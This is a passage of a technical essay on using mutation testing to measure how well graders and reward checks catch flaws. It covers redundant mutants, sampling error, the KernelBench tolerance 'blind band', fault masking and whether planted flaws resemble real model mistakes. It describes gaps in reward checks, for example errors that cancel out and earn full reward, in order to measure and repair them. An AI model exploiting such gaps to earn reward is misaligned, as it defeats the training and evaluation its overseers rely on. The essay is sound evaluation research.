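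*Cerebro* defines the subsuming mutation score as the share of mutants killed after redundant ones are removed. For `larger` it is 1/2. It can differ much more from the ordinary score, as in an example that Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2016) give in *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants*. There are ten mutants, one of which no test kills. A single test kills seven of the other nine, for an ordinary score of 78%. But only three of the nine aren't redundant, and the test kills one of them, for a subsuming score of 33%.

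Most mutants are redundant. *Birgitta Lindström*, a University of Skövde page about a project to remove redundant mutants, puts the share at 90% or more, and sometimes 99%. Redundancy affects research results as well as scores. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) describes a large study by Papadakis and colleagues in which experiments could reach different conclusions once the researchers accounted for subsumed mutants. Redundancy can cause errors in either direction, because surviving duplicates, as *Mutation Analysis* notes, make the remaining work look larger than it is.

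Near-duplicate flaws distort a grader's score in the same way. Suppose a tester makes ten mutated versions of a recipe. Eight change a quantity to something absurd, one adds a false claim about the ingredients, and one drops an allergy warning. A rubric that checks quantities but not facts or safety catches eight of the ten versions, for a mutation score of 80%, but only one of the three kinds of flaw.

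Redundant mutants are harder to find for a judge than for a test suite. In software, the tester runs every test on every mutant and compares which tests kill which mutants. Many rubrics or judges could stand in for the tests, but one mutant subsumes another only if *every* test that kills the first also kills the second, and a single stray verdict from a noisy judge breaks that condition. Similarity between mutants isn't a reliable guide to redundancy either, since the judge treated Mohammadi's four invented promises very differently. A workable compromise is to use several wordings of each flaw and average the results within each flaw type first.

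### Sampling error, and mutants that share a parent

If a grader catches 82 of 100 mutated responses, another 100 made in the same way would probably give a somewhat different count. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) = 0.075

So the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 90%, and two graders that score 82% and 78% on separate samples of this size are indistinguishable. The interval for the hard flaws is much wider. The grader caught 6 of 20, and the Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 15% to 52%. Planting more hard flaws would narrow this interval far more than planting more flaws overall.

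In *How Hard Does Mutation Analysis Have to Be, Anyway?*, Gopinath, Alipour and colleagues solve this formula for the number of mutants a tester needs. In the worst case, a margin of error of one percentage point requires 9,604 mutants, however large the program is. By the same formula, a margin of five points requires about 385.

These numbers assume that each result is independent of the others, which is rarely true of mutants with the same parent. All the flawed versions of one recipe are graded with the same rubric. If that rubric has no criterion on factual accuracy, every factual flaw planted in the recipe is likely to survive, and testing a tenth adds little information to the first. This effect can be strong in software. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) made every mutant that their operators and filters allowed in the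 lines affected by 1,502 bug fixes. In more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none.

The formula that Hossain and colleagues used for judges with overlapping errors also applies here. Suppose the 100 mutated responses come evenly from ten parents, and results within a parent have a correlation of 0.3. Ten mutants of one parent are then equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent ones, so the whole set is equivalent to about 27. The margin grows from 7.5 points to about 14.5.

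Gopinath and colleagues argue that similarity among mutants is helpful, because testing one of ten identical mutants gives the result for all ten. But they are asking how well a sample of one program's mutants predicts the score on the full set. Someone testing a grader usually wants to know how it will do on tasks that weren't in the test, and for that the number of parents matters more than the number of mutants.

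A simple fix is to resample whole parents. The tester draws parents at random with replacement, keeps all the mutants of each, recalculates the score, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the interval. Many studies don't do this. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), for example, lists the fact that its mutants are not independent as an unsolved limitation.

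### A careful case: the GPU-kernel study

The most careful transfer of mutation testing to a graded check used as a reward is *Measuring the Checker*, from September 2026. The check belongs to KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. KernelBench runs each submitted kernel and a trusted reference on five random inputs and compares the outputs number by number. A number passes if:

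|error| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference value|

Some tolerance is unavoidable because computers round when they do arithmetic with fractions, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different sums. The verdicts are used to rank models publicly and as rewards in reinforcement learning.

The reference implementations ultimately call closed-source libraries, whose code outsiders can't mutate. So the researchers had a language model write a correct kernel for each of 188 problems, keeping only kernels that agreed with the official reference. They then used 124 fixed rules to plant faults in these kernels, one at a time.

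| Stage | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Made by the rules | 10,303 |
| Failed to compile | −1,594 |
| Compiled to the same code as another mutant or the original | −456 |
| No known valid input exposes the fault | −869 |
| Counted in the score | 7,384 |

The last and most unusual removal drops every mutant that lacks a "kill witness", an input on which the mutant fails the check and the correct kernel passes. Every mutant left in the denominator is therefore provably detectable, so nobody has to guess which survivors are equivalent. The 869 mutants without a witness may be equivalent, or they may be real bugs that no comparison of outputs can reveal, such as a write past the end of an array that lands in unused memory.

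The official check missed 1,248 of the 7,384 witnessed mutants, or 16.9%. If all 869 excluded mutants were real faults, it would have missed 25.7%. The witnessed miss rate is a lower bound that rises as the search for witnesses improves. Inputs written by a language model exposed 431 mutants that had survived everything tried before. Without those inputs, these mutants would have been excluded too, and the measured miss rate would have been only about 12%.

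The misses were far from even across types of fault.

| Type of fault | Mutants | Missed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% | Plus becomes minus |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% | Rows and columns swapped |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% | Wrong choice between tied values |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% | The last, partly filled block skipped |
| Synchronization | 400 | 27.8% | Threads no longer wait for each other |
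| Precision | 271 | 78.6% | Sums kept in 16-bit numbers |

(Some counts differ slightly between parts of the paper; for example, the types above add up to 7,362.) Arithmetic faults make up 45% of the mutants and pull the average miss rate down. If each type counted equally, the miss rate would be 27.9%. Redundancy also affects the table, because a single rule, which stores results as 16-bit numbers, accounts for 169 of the roughly 213 missed precision faults. Without that rule, the check misses about half of the precision faults instead of 78.6%.

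The miss rate varied as much across problems as across faults. The check missed 10% of the faults in the median problem and between 40% and 73% in the worst ones. Across random sets of ten problems, the overall miss rate fell between 8% and 29% in the middle 90% of draws. Ten parents is a realistic number for a test of a rubric, so such a test could be similarly imprecise. By the usual square-root rule, using all 188 problems cuts the uncertainty to about two and a half percentage points either way.

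#### The blind band

The tolerance creates a range of errors that the check can't detect, which the researchers call a blind band. In one KernelBench problem, the kernel applies softmax to 393,216 numbers, turning them into positive fractions that add up to 1. The average output is therefore about 0.0000025. But the check accepts any error up to 0.01, thousands of times larger, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. With only 64 numbers, the outputs are larger, and the biggest error that passes is 39% of the correct value.

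Other faults go undetected because of the choice of inputs. The official inputs all lie between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero, so deleting it changes nothing when there are no negative numbers. Drawing more random inputs from the same range would never expose that fault.

#### Why harsher inputs aren't always better

An obvious remedy is to use more extreme inputs, but large inputs can make the check reject correct kernels. In a sum of 4,096 products whose positive and negative terms mostly cancel, the answer is small, so the tolerance is small too, but the rounding errors grow with the size of the terms. These false rejections began once the researchers scaled such inputs up by a factor of more than about 300. Large inputs that all have the same sign are safe because the sum and the tolerance grow along with the rounding errors.

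For this reason, every new input had to pass a validity gate: if the correct kernel fails on it, the input is thrown out. The researchers also rebuilt a published recipe for random stress tests that has no such gate. It caught 86.2% of the faults, but rejected correct kernels 107 times. They worked from the paper's description, as no code was available, so the original may behave somewhat differently. (An earlier guess of theirs about another protocol's inputs had also produced false rejections, and there the guess turned out to be at fault.)

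They then examined KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version of the benchmark that rescales the inputs in four ways and cuts the tolerance to 0.001. It catches 8.5 percentage points more of the faults, 4.0 from the rescaled inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerance. Its developers hadn't been able to measure this split. The rescalings don't change the shape of an input, so they can't expose faults that appear only when the last block of data is partly empty.

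#### Two inputs instead of five

Once the researchers had a table of which input kills which mutant, they could choose inputs that complement one another. Their method picks the input that kills the most mutants, then the one that kills the most of those remaining, and so on. Two inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. Typically one of the two was an ordinary random input and the other targeted a particular weakness.

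The 98.0% overstates how well the inputs work, since the method chose them to kill the same mutants they were scored on. With five chosen inputs, the score reaches 100%. The researchers therefore repeated the selection using half of each problem's mutants and scored the result on the other half, where two inputs caught 94.8%, still 12 points more than the official check. But they split the mutants individually, so the same rules made the mutants in both halves. Inputs chosen to catch a missing barrier in one place will probably catch one in another, so the 94.8% is weaker evidence that the inputs would catch a kind of fault that no rule produces. Holding out all the mutants made by certain rules would have been a harder test.

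Two whole-network problems in the benchmark had to be dropped for a different reason. Their official references fall outside KernelBench's own tolerance when compared with the same calculation at higher precision, so no check of this kind can grade them fairly. Some writing tasks probably can't be graded fairly either, if experts can't agree on which responses are good.

According to the paper, the score can show that one check catches faults that another misses, or that a check misses particular faults, but it can't guarantee that a kernel that passes is correct.

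### What prose has no equivalent for

Most of this procedure relies on running the mutants, and you can't run an essay.

| Step for kernels | Closest step for prose |
|---|---|
| Discard mutants that don't compile | Have a person or model check that the edited text makes sense |
| Compare compiled code to find duplicates and equivalent mutants | None; comparing texts finds only word-for-word copies |
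| Require an input that exposes the fault | Require evidence that the edit contradicts, where there is any |
| Discard inputs on which the correct kernel fails | Discard criteria that several different good responses fail |
| Choose inputs from a table of exact results | Choose criteria from a table of noisy verdicts |
| Score on mutants not used to choose the inputs | The same |

The biggest loss in applying mutation testing to graders is the witness, though testers can still get something close to one for some edits. Software can recompute a multiplication, search a source for an invented quotation, count words, run a code sample, or inspect a database, as Abrich did with AppWorld. It would make sense to report the score on these edits separately, because nobody can dispute which of them count in the denominator. But that score shouldn't be used to judge how well a grader catches other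 flaws, such as bad advice and muddled explanations, which may well be harder to catch.

The blind band for kernels has a counterpart in judges. When a catch requires a minimum drop in score, as in Mubric, small but serious flaws can go undetected. Lowering the minimum catches more of them but also causes more false alarms, because rereading a response can shift its score, much as rounding shifts the output of a correct kernel. A formula gives the size of the band for kernels, but for a judge someone has to measure it by scoring the same responses repeatedly.

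One experiment in the kernel study may be relevant to rubric writing. The researchers asked a language model to write inputs that would kill 1,154 mutants that the official inputs had missed. When the prompt warned only that tests may miss subtle bugs, the model's inputs killed 42.9% of the mutants. They killed 61.0% when the prompt described the fault types and the safe range of inputs, and 57.3% when it included ten of the mutated lines. The 61.0% comes from more attempts, so the last two figures are too close to rank. Still, knowing which types of flaw a grader misses seems at least as useful for repairing it as seeing a few examples, which is what Mubric gives its revision model.

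### Google doesn't use the score

Google has run mutation testing for more than a decade without setting a target score. The prototype came out of a hackathon in the winter of 2013, and Petrović (2021) recalls that it listed the surviving mutants. It listed thousands for a handful of files, and Petrović gave up reading after a few minutes. Scoring Google's two billion lines of code would have taken far too much computation. Petrović and colleagues also found the score "neither concrete nor actionable", because a developer can't tell from a percentage which test to write.

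The system runs when a developer submits a change for review. It mutates only changed lines that the tests already run, and makes at most one mutant per line. It then shows the developer and reviewers a few of the surviving mutants, up to about seven per file, as comments on the code. A reviewer can click "Please fix", and anyone involved can click "Not useful".

At first, developers classed 85% of the mutants as unproductive, meaning they were equivalent or a test to kill them would make the test suite worse. For example, a mutant might change the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 items to 16. A test could detect the change, but it would then fail whenever someone adjusted the number for a good reason. Rules based on their feedback now prevent such mutants, along with those in logging statements and timeouts, and the productive share has risen from 15% to 89%.

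That 89% probably overstates how often developers act on the mutants they see, since only about 3% of those shown received a click of either kind. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2023), in *Please fix this mutant*, followed 2,806 mutants through code review and found that developers resolved 38% of them, and 60% of those a reviewer had endorsed. They give another reason not to watch the mutation score, which can rise or fall between two versions of a change merely because the code now yields more or fewer mutants.

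The approach was still in use at Google in 2024, when Petrović said in the SE Radio interview that around 90% of mutants were useful and guessed that more than half of Google's engineers see mutants in their normal work. A later Google tool, *MuRS*, learns from past feedback which mutants to hide or show first, so engineers no longer have to write every rule by hand. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020) describes a similar system that Facebook built, which also shows mutants during code review.

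People who write rubrics could work this way. A tahini recipe that got a perfect score despite a false claim shows a rubric writer what to fix much better than "74% of flaws detected" does. The writer needs to see only one survivor per gap, and a "Not useful" button would keep them from adding a criterion for every spelling mistake. Google also relies on reviewers to reject bad tests, a safeguard that an automatic loop like Mubric's lacks.

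A list of surviving mutants doesn't help choose between two graders for a training run. Google's system also favours operators whose mutants have often survived in similar code, so the share that survives doesn't estimate the share that would survive in a random sample. A tester who wants both a list of weaknesses to fix and a measurement needs two sets of mutants, one chosen to be useful and one chosen at random.

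### What to report about a grader

A short table of the results is much more informative than a percentage. Here is an invented example for the grader that caught 82 of 100 flaws.

| Flaw type | Mutated responses flagged | Clean parents flagged | Paired discrimination | Verdicts that changed on a second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76 of 80 | 4 of 80 | 0.90 | 3% |
| Hard | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.05 | 20% |

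The grader detects easy flaws well but hard ones hardly at all, a difference that can't be seen from the 82% alone. It flags the clean parents of the hard flaws almost as often as the flawed versions, so a policy trained against it would have little incentive to avoid those flaws.

A report on a real grader should also include:

- False alarms on harmless edits as well as on clean parents.
- An interval for each flaw type, calculated by resampling whole parents, along with the number of parents. A hundred mutants of five responses are a small sample.
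- The number of repeat readings, and the exact rubric, judge model, prompt and date. Results can shift after a mere software update, as Mohammadi's did.
- How many mutants the tester excluded and why, with the score recalculated as if the doubtful ones were all real flaws. For the kernel check, this gives a miss rate of 16.9% to 25.7%.
- Results on held-out operators, which nobody used to write or revise the rubric. The kernel study's two-input suites lost about three points on new mutants made by familiar rules, and a rubric will probably lose more on flaws of an unfamiliar kind.

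## Does catching single flaws imply catching combined ones?

Most of the tests described so far plant one flaw at a time, but a bad response often has several. When Yang and colleagues mined Mubric's operators, they had a language model record each defect in a worse answer separately, but Mubric never recombines those defects.

Software testers also mostly plant one fault at a time, which they justify with the coupling hypothesis. The hypothesis has a very good record in software, but there is little direct evidence on whether it holds for graders.

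### What the hypothesis claims

In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed the coupling effect, the idea that test data that catches every simple error is "so sensitive that it also implicitly distinguishes more complex errors". Taken literally, this allows no exceptions, but Budd and colleagues published one in 1980. Their program checks four yes-or-no conditions and acts if the first and third have the same answer. Each mutant makes one of the program's rules depend on a condition that it should ignore. Eight test inputs kill all the non-equivalent mutants. But a program that acts if the second and fourth conditions have the same answer would also pass all eight tests, because in each input either both pairs of answers match or neither does.

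Offutt later replaced the original statement with two weaker ones, which Jia and Harman quote:

- The coupling effect hypothesis says that tests which detect all the simple faults in a program will detect a high percentage of the complex ones.
- The mutation coupling effect hypothesis says that tests which kill all the mutants with one change will kill a large percentage of the mutants with several changes.

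The second statement is much easier to check, because a computer can generate mutants with two changes as easily as mutants with one. But a complex bug in a real program may look nothing like two small mutations put together, so evidence for the second statement doesn't establish the first.

*Fault-Based Testing* gives the reasoning behind both. A complex change amounts to several small ones. A test that catches one of the small changes alone may also catch the whole, if the others don't hide its effect. Testers call this hiding "masking", and the hypothesis depends on how often it happens.

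### How two faults can cancel

This function converts a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit:

```
def fahrenheit(c):
    return c * 9 / 5 + 32
```

Fault A multiplies by 2 instead of 9/5, and fault B adds 30 instead of 32.

| Version | Formula | `fahrenheit(10)` | `fahrenheit(0)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | `c * 9 / 5 + 32` | 50 | 32 |
| Fault A | `c * 2 + 32` | 52 | 32 |
| Fault B | `c * 9 / 5 + 30` | 48 | 30 |
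| Both faults | `c * 2 + 30` | 50 | 30 |

A test that 10 °C converts to 50 °F catches either fault alone. With both faults, one error adds 2 degrees and the other subtracts 2, so the test passes. The function is still wrong at every other temperature, so a second test at any of them would kill the version with both faults. To survive a whole test suite, a pair of faults has to cancel on every test that would catch either one alone, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

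### Offutt's experiment

Offutt's 1992 study measured how often tests that catch single flaws also catch combined ones. An earlier experiment by Lipton and Sayward had used one small program, FIND, and a sample of its mutants with two, three or four changes. According to Jia and Harman, Offutt added two more small programs, MID and TRITYP, and used every possible mutant with two changes. Tests designed to kill the mutants with one change killed over 99% of those with two or three.

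*A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs* (Bybro, 2003) reports Offutt's numbers for a program that deals with triangles. The program had 951 mutants with one change and 350,982 with two. Tests that killed all the single-change mutants missed only ten of the two-change mutants, or about one in 35,000.

Adding more faults makes complete cancellation even less likely. *A Model to Estimate First-Order Mutation Coverage from Higher-Order Mutation Coverage* (2016) cites evidence that as more faults are combined, fewer mutants pass the tests that detect each of their faults.

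Bybro concludes from Offutt's result only that two bugs that testers can catch separately will rarely cancel each other out, and cautions that nobody knows whether mutants with two changes are good models of complex bugs. The project description *EXACT Experimental Analysis of the Coupling Effect Hypothesis in Software Testing* similarly criticizes nearly all studies of the coupling effect for using small programs and artificial faults.

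### Why masking should be rare

In *The Theory of Composite Faults*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2017) propose the composite fault hypothesis: a test that catches a fault when it is the only one in the program will very probably still catch it when there is a second. Unlike the original coupling effect hypothesis, this also covers test suites that miss some of the simple faults.

They split a program into two steps, each with a fault. In `fahrenheit`, the first step multiplies and the second adds. For an input of 10, the first step should produce 18, but fault A makes it produce 20. The faulty second step masks this only if it turns 20 into 50, the correct final answer.

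Suppose the second step has m possible inputs and n possible outputs. There are n^m functions it could be. Requiring one particular output for one particular input leaves n^(m−1) of them, so the share that would mask the first fault is:

n^(m−1) / n^m = 1/n

If the second step is equally likely to be any of these functions, the chance of masking is therefore 1/n. That is about one in four billion for a 32-bit whole number, but one in two for a yes-or-no output.

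Real faults aren't equally likely, because most are small departures from correct code. Gopinath and colleagues argue that masking is still unlikely. The correct second step would turn 20 into 52, which the test rejects, and a slightly wrong second step should give a result near 52. The argument isn't conclusive, since in `fahrenheit` a small slip is enough to produce 50 instead of 52. They acknowledge that it needs checking against data.

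The formula also assumes that the two faults are separable. The Python line `x, y = y, x` swaps two variables. Changing the first name on the right gives both variables the value of `x`, and changing the second gives both the value of `y`. With both changes, the line becomes `x, y = x, y` and does nothing. Doing nothing isn't a mixture of the two single faults, so Gopinath and colleagues treat it as a new fault, which the theory doesn't cover. (In this case, any test that uses two different values catches all three versions.)

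### What happened in real code

Gopinath and colleagues tested the theory on 25 Java libraries from the Apache Commons project. They took old changes from each library's history and undid them one at a time in the latest version, keeping the reversals that compiled and made at least one test fail. Then they undid two changes at once. Across 1,126 pairs, about 99.9% of the tests that failed for one of the changes alone also failed for the pair. Only 56 pairs were harder to detect than their parts.

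In commons-math, the largest library, the researchers combined up to 64 changes, and the proportion was still 99.0%. With two changes, 0.4% of the failing tests started to pass again, and with 64 changes, 1.4% did. The theory predicts a constant rate, so this small rise doesn't quite fit it. But an average of about 220 tests failed with 64 changes, so there was no danger of missing the problem altogether.

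The library commons-beanutils was an exception. An average of 4.8 tests failed when its changes were applied separately but only 1.6 when they were applied in pairs, so two thirds of the failures disappeared. The library had only five usable changes, which make at most ten pairs, and pairs with many failing tests dominate the overall average. Masking can therefore be common in one program but barely affect that average.

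The 99.9% figure is probably too optimistic for graders. Commons-math has about 85,000 lines, so two random changes to it are usually unrelated. Two flaws in a 300-word answer are much closer together, and the same judge reads both.

The 1/n formula also suggests that a verifier that checks only final answers is more likely to miss combined flaws when there are few possible answers. Suppose a solution to a maths problem contains two mistakes, each of which would give a wrong answer by itself. If the second mistake happens to restore the correct answer, the verifier gives the solution full reward. This is unlikely when the answer is a large number, but the formula gives a 25% chance for a multiple-choice problem with four options and 50% for a yes-or-no question.

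### When a rubric guarantees it

Sometimes the structure of what is being checked rules out masking. Okun, Black and Yesha (2004), in *Fault Classes and Fault Coupling in Boolean Specifications*, proved this for some kinds of fault in logical expressions built from a restricted set of operators. Tests that catch two such faults separately can't miss the combination. (Confusingly, the paper's term for such a miss is "fault coupling".) A weighted rubric also has a simple structure, and a similar guarantee holds under one condition.

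Call the loss on a criterion the original response's score on it minus the altered response's score. The drop in the total is the weighted average of the losses:

drop = sum of (weight × loss) / sum of weights

Suppose that no weight is negative and that, on every criterion, the response with both flaws loses at least as much as either response with one flaw:

loss(A and B) ≥ the larger of loss(A) and loss(B)

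The combined loss on each criterion is then at least loss(A). Multiplying both sides by a weight that isn't negative preserves the inequality, and so does adding up the criteria, so the total drop for the pair is at least the drop for A alone. The same reasoning works for B. Therefore:

drop(A and B) ≥ the larger of drop(A) and drop(B)

If a catch means a drop of at least 8 points and the grader catches either flaw alone, it must also catch the pair. The same holds for Mubric's other definition of a catch, a drop of at least 2 points on any one criterion, because that criterion loses at least as much when both flaws are present. Negative weights don't change this, since a weight of −4 for making a mistake is equivalent, apart from a constant, to a weight of 4 for avoiding it.

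Here is an invented rubric for the tahini recipe, with each criterion scored from 0 to 4:

| Criterion | Weight | Original | False claim | No allergy warning | Both flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities are right | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Facts are right | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Warns about sesame allergy | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 100 | | 100 | 75 | 83.3 | 58.3 |

The flaws affect different criteria, so the drops of 25 and 16.7 points add up to 41.7. The drops from most random pairs of flaws in a long response should add up in the same way.

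The condition is also stronger than necessary. If the pair lowers every criterion's score at least as much as B alone does, the pair's total drop is at least B's, whatever happens to A's penalty. So a pair can escape a grader that catches both flaws separately only if each flaw reduces the other's penalty on some criterion.

### Errors that agree with each other

Mubric's question about how many words people speak each day shows how two flaws could hide each other. The original and mutated responses both assume that 6 billion people each talk for an hour and put the total at about 47 trillion words, but the mutated one miscalculates 130 × 60 as 78,000 words a person instead of 7,800.

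Under the revised rubric, the judge gave the mutated response 0 out of 4 for arithmetic. Its published explanation was that 6 billion times 78,000 is 468 trillion, not 47 trillion. The explanation didn't mention that 130 × 60 isn't 78,000, so the judge seems to have detected that 78,000 and 47 trillion were inconsistent, but not that 78,000 was wrong.

Now suppose that a second edit changes the total to 468 trillion.

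| Version | Words per person | Total given | 6 billion × words per person | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,800 | 47 trillion | 47 trillion | Yes |
| First edit only | 78,000 | 47 trillion | 468 trillion | No |
| Second edit only | 7,800 | 468 trillion | 47 trillion | No |
| Both edits | 78,000 | 468 trillion | 468 trillion | Yes |

A judge that checks only the last multiplication would catch either edit alone but miss the two together, just as the test at 10 °C misses the pair of faults in `fahrenheit`. The response with both edits is worse than the one with only the first, because its final answer is ten times too large. But if the judge gave it full marks for arithmetic, adding the second edit would raise the total from 82.35 back to 100. The condition in the derivation fails on this criterion because each flaw alone loses many points and the pair loses none.

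Yang and colleagues didn't test this version, so we don't know how the judge would score it. A strong model would probably catch that 130 × 60 isn't 78,000, but the judge in the experiment might well miss it, since it missed even the contradiction under the old wording.

The version with both edits is also the more natural mistake. Someone who miscalculates 130 × 60 will usually carry the wrong number forward and arrive at 468 trillion. An operator that breaks only one step creates a contradiction that an unintentional mistake would not, which may make the flaw easier to catch.

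There is some evidence that consistency misleads judges. Taşaltı and colleagues tested three judges on mathematical reasoning. Two were more likely to accept a wrong final answer when the solution repeated it throughout, but the third became stricter.

### When the second flaw costs nothing

A grader can catch every pair of flaws without penalizing the second flaw in each. In the arithmetic example, one error lowered the criterion's score from 4 to 0, so more arithmetic errors can't lower it further. The guarantee still holds, because a response with ten errors loses as much as a response with one.

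This matters for training because the algorithm compares responses with one another. Suppose a policy writes eight responses, all with one arithmetic error and four with a second. If the first error already loses all the marks for the criterion, all eight get the same score, and training doesn't discourage the second error. Pass/fail criteria have this problem from the first mistake onwards. A similar problem arises if the training code replaces negative totals with zero, since further errors can't lower a score that has already reached zero.

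An obvious flaw might have the same effect by distracting the judge from other flaws. If a response opens in the wrong language, a judge may mark it down for that but miss a wrong dose it would have caught if the dose were the only flaw. The response with both flaws still scores below the original, so a tester would record a kill even though the wrong dose didn't lower the score. Scoring each criterion in a separate call, as Mubric does, should reduce this risk, though each call still includes the whole response.

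Judges that give one overall mark are harder to reason about because there are no separate deductions to add up. For example, one edit might delete the explanation of a difficult step, making the response look thin, and another might add a paragraph of filler, making it look padded. A judge that goes by general impression might mark down the response for either edit alone but find nothing odd about the version with both, which is the same length as the original. A rubric with a criterion for the missing explanation would still catch the deletion. Whether overall judges behave like this is an open question.

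Two harmless edits can also create a flaw together. Suppose a medicine has a limit of eight tablets a day, and an answer recommends one tablet every six hours, or four a day. Changing "one tablet" to "two tablets" or "six hours" to "three hours" raises the dose to eight a day, but making both changes raises it to 16. If staying within the limit is all that matters, a tester who screens edits one at a time would discard both as harmless and never see the overdose. The coupling hypothesis doesn't help, because neither edit is a flaw on its own that the grader could catch.

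### Answers with more and more errors

The closest thing to a direct test with several planted flaws is a study that varies how many errors an answer contains. In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) started with 100 questions and answers from Natural Questions, a collection of Google search queries. They had a language model paraphrase each correct answer and then write four more versions, each with more factual errors than the last. They ranked the facts in each answer by importance and spread the errors evenly, so that each step altered a mix of major and minor facts.

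They then measured the correlation between each grader's score and the version number. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score fell in a straight line as the version number rose.

| Grader | Correlation between score and error level |
|---|---|
| Six language models giving a score directly | −0.62 to −0.74 |
| RAGAS, which splits the answer into claims and checks each one | −0.87 |
| Two cheaper versions of the claim-by-claim method | −0.82 and −0.83 |

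Every grader generally gave lower scores to answers with more errors. The average RAGAS score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, which matches the roughly 20% of facts that remained unchanged in the worst version. Scores from Prometheus, a judge model trained specifically to apply rubrics, fell much more gradually. It often marked correct answers down too much or wrong ones too little.

These results fit the derivation, since a grader that counts wrong claims adds a separate loss for each one. But the results don't test coupling, because Gharsallah and colleagues never compared an answer containing two errors with answers containing each error alone. A correlation over all the versions could also be strong even if a few pairs of errors masked each other completely.

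Their published example contains such a pair, at least for a reader who relies on consistency. The correct answer says that Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776, two days after voting for independence on July 2. The first altered version changes only the adoption date, to August 5, so it implies that July 2 is two days before August 5. The next version changes "two days" to "several days", and the one after that changes July 2 to August 2. The dates then agree again, although three details are wrong. (The name "Fourth of July" still shows that the August date is wrong.) A grader that checks each claim against the correct answer would still catch the errors, but one that looks for contradictions would no longer have its best evidence, the mismatched dates.

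### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test needs four versions of each response: the original, one with flaw A, one with flaw B, and one with both. The grader scores each version without seeing the others. The main result would be:

masking rate = pairs that survive / all pairs whose two flaws the grader catches separately

The size of each drop also shows whether the second flaw still costs anything. Here are three possible outcomes, with a catch defined as a drop of at least 8 points:

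| Drop for A | Drop for B | Drop for both | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 25 | The penalties add up |
| 15 | 10 | 15 | The grader catches the pair, but B costs nothing once A is present |
| 15 | 10 | 3 | The flaws mask each other |

Noise could look like masking, because a judge that catches a flaw on one reading may miss it on the next even without a second flaw present. The tester should select the flaws using one set of readings, then score the single-flaw versions again alongside the pairs. If the judge misses 5% of the single flaws on the second reading, a 5% miss rate for pairs is no evidence of masking.

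The choice of pairs matters even more. Random pairs would show how often masking happens by accident, which may be almost never, judging by the Apache results. A second group should contain pairs of flaws that depend on each other, such as a wrong number and a conclusion adjusted to match it. Averaging the two groups would hide any masking in the second, much as the overall figure hid the result for commons-beanutils.

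Someone also has to check that each combined version is worse than the original, because two flaws can cancel out. In a recipe that serves four, doubling every quantity without changing the serving count is a flaw, and so is changing "serves four" to "serves eight" without changing the quantities. Making both changes produces a correct recipe, so a grader that gives it full marks is right.

If 300 independent pairs produced no survivors, the true masking rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. Each pair should come from a different original response, since a grader tends to catch or miss flaws planted in the same response together. The same scores would also show how the penalty for B changes when the response already contains A. This change may be more useful than the masking rate for evaluating a reward, because a policy early in training rarely writes a response with only one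 flaw.

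## Do planted flaws stand in for the mistakes models really make?

A grader could catch every flaw a tester plants, alone or in pairs, and still miss the mistakes a model makes on its own. Software testers have the same worry about mutants and have been comparing them with real bugs since the 1990s. Roughly, they have found that mutants are good enough for finding missing tests and usually for comparing test suites. But most individual mutants don't behave like any real bug, and some real bugs don't resemble any mutant. The evidence about graders is far more limited and less encouraging.

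### Small mistakes and missing operators

The competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that real programs are close to correct, justifies testing with tiny faults. If it is true, a small change to a correct program should produce something a programmer might have written.

Gay and Salahirad point out in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* that real faults often span several lines and need complex fixes, so mutants don't look much like them. A mutant only has to behave like a real fault, meaning that the same tests catch both.

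Even a very small mistake can fail this condition if no operator produces it. Suppose a programmer writes `larger` so that it compares the two numbers as text:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if str(a) > str(b):
        return a
    return b
```

This version treats 9 as larger than 10, because "9" comes after "1" in text order. The three tests that gave `larger` a mutation score of 1 use only single digits, so this version passes all of them. A mutation operator that converts numbers to text would have exposed this gap in the tests, but no standard set includes one.

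### Real bugs compared with mutants

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) studied Space, a C program developed at the European Space Agency, using 38 faults that people had corrected during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each and measured what share of the real faults and of the mutants each suite caught. The median was 76% for real faults and 75% for mutants.

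They also used seven smaller programs in which people had planted faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. The suites' average detection rates were between 6 and 34 percentage points lower for these faults than for the mutants. The likely reason is that the people who prepared the programs had thrown out 38% of the proposed faults for being too easy to detect, and only 18% for being too hard. An expert who tests a grader only on subtle flaws will make it look worse in the same way.

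Equal averages don't show that the suites best at killing mutants are also best at catching real faults. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the experiment on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between killing mutants and catching real faults.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, worked on a much larger scale, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes the fault. For 73% of the faults, adding this test killed mutants that the rest of the suite had missed. They called these faults coupled to mutants.

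But a new test may kill more mutants only because it runs code that no other test runs. Just and colleagues therefore separated the tests that increased code coverage from those that didn't.

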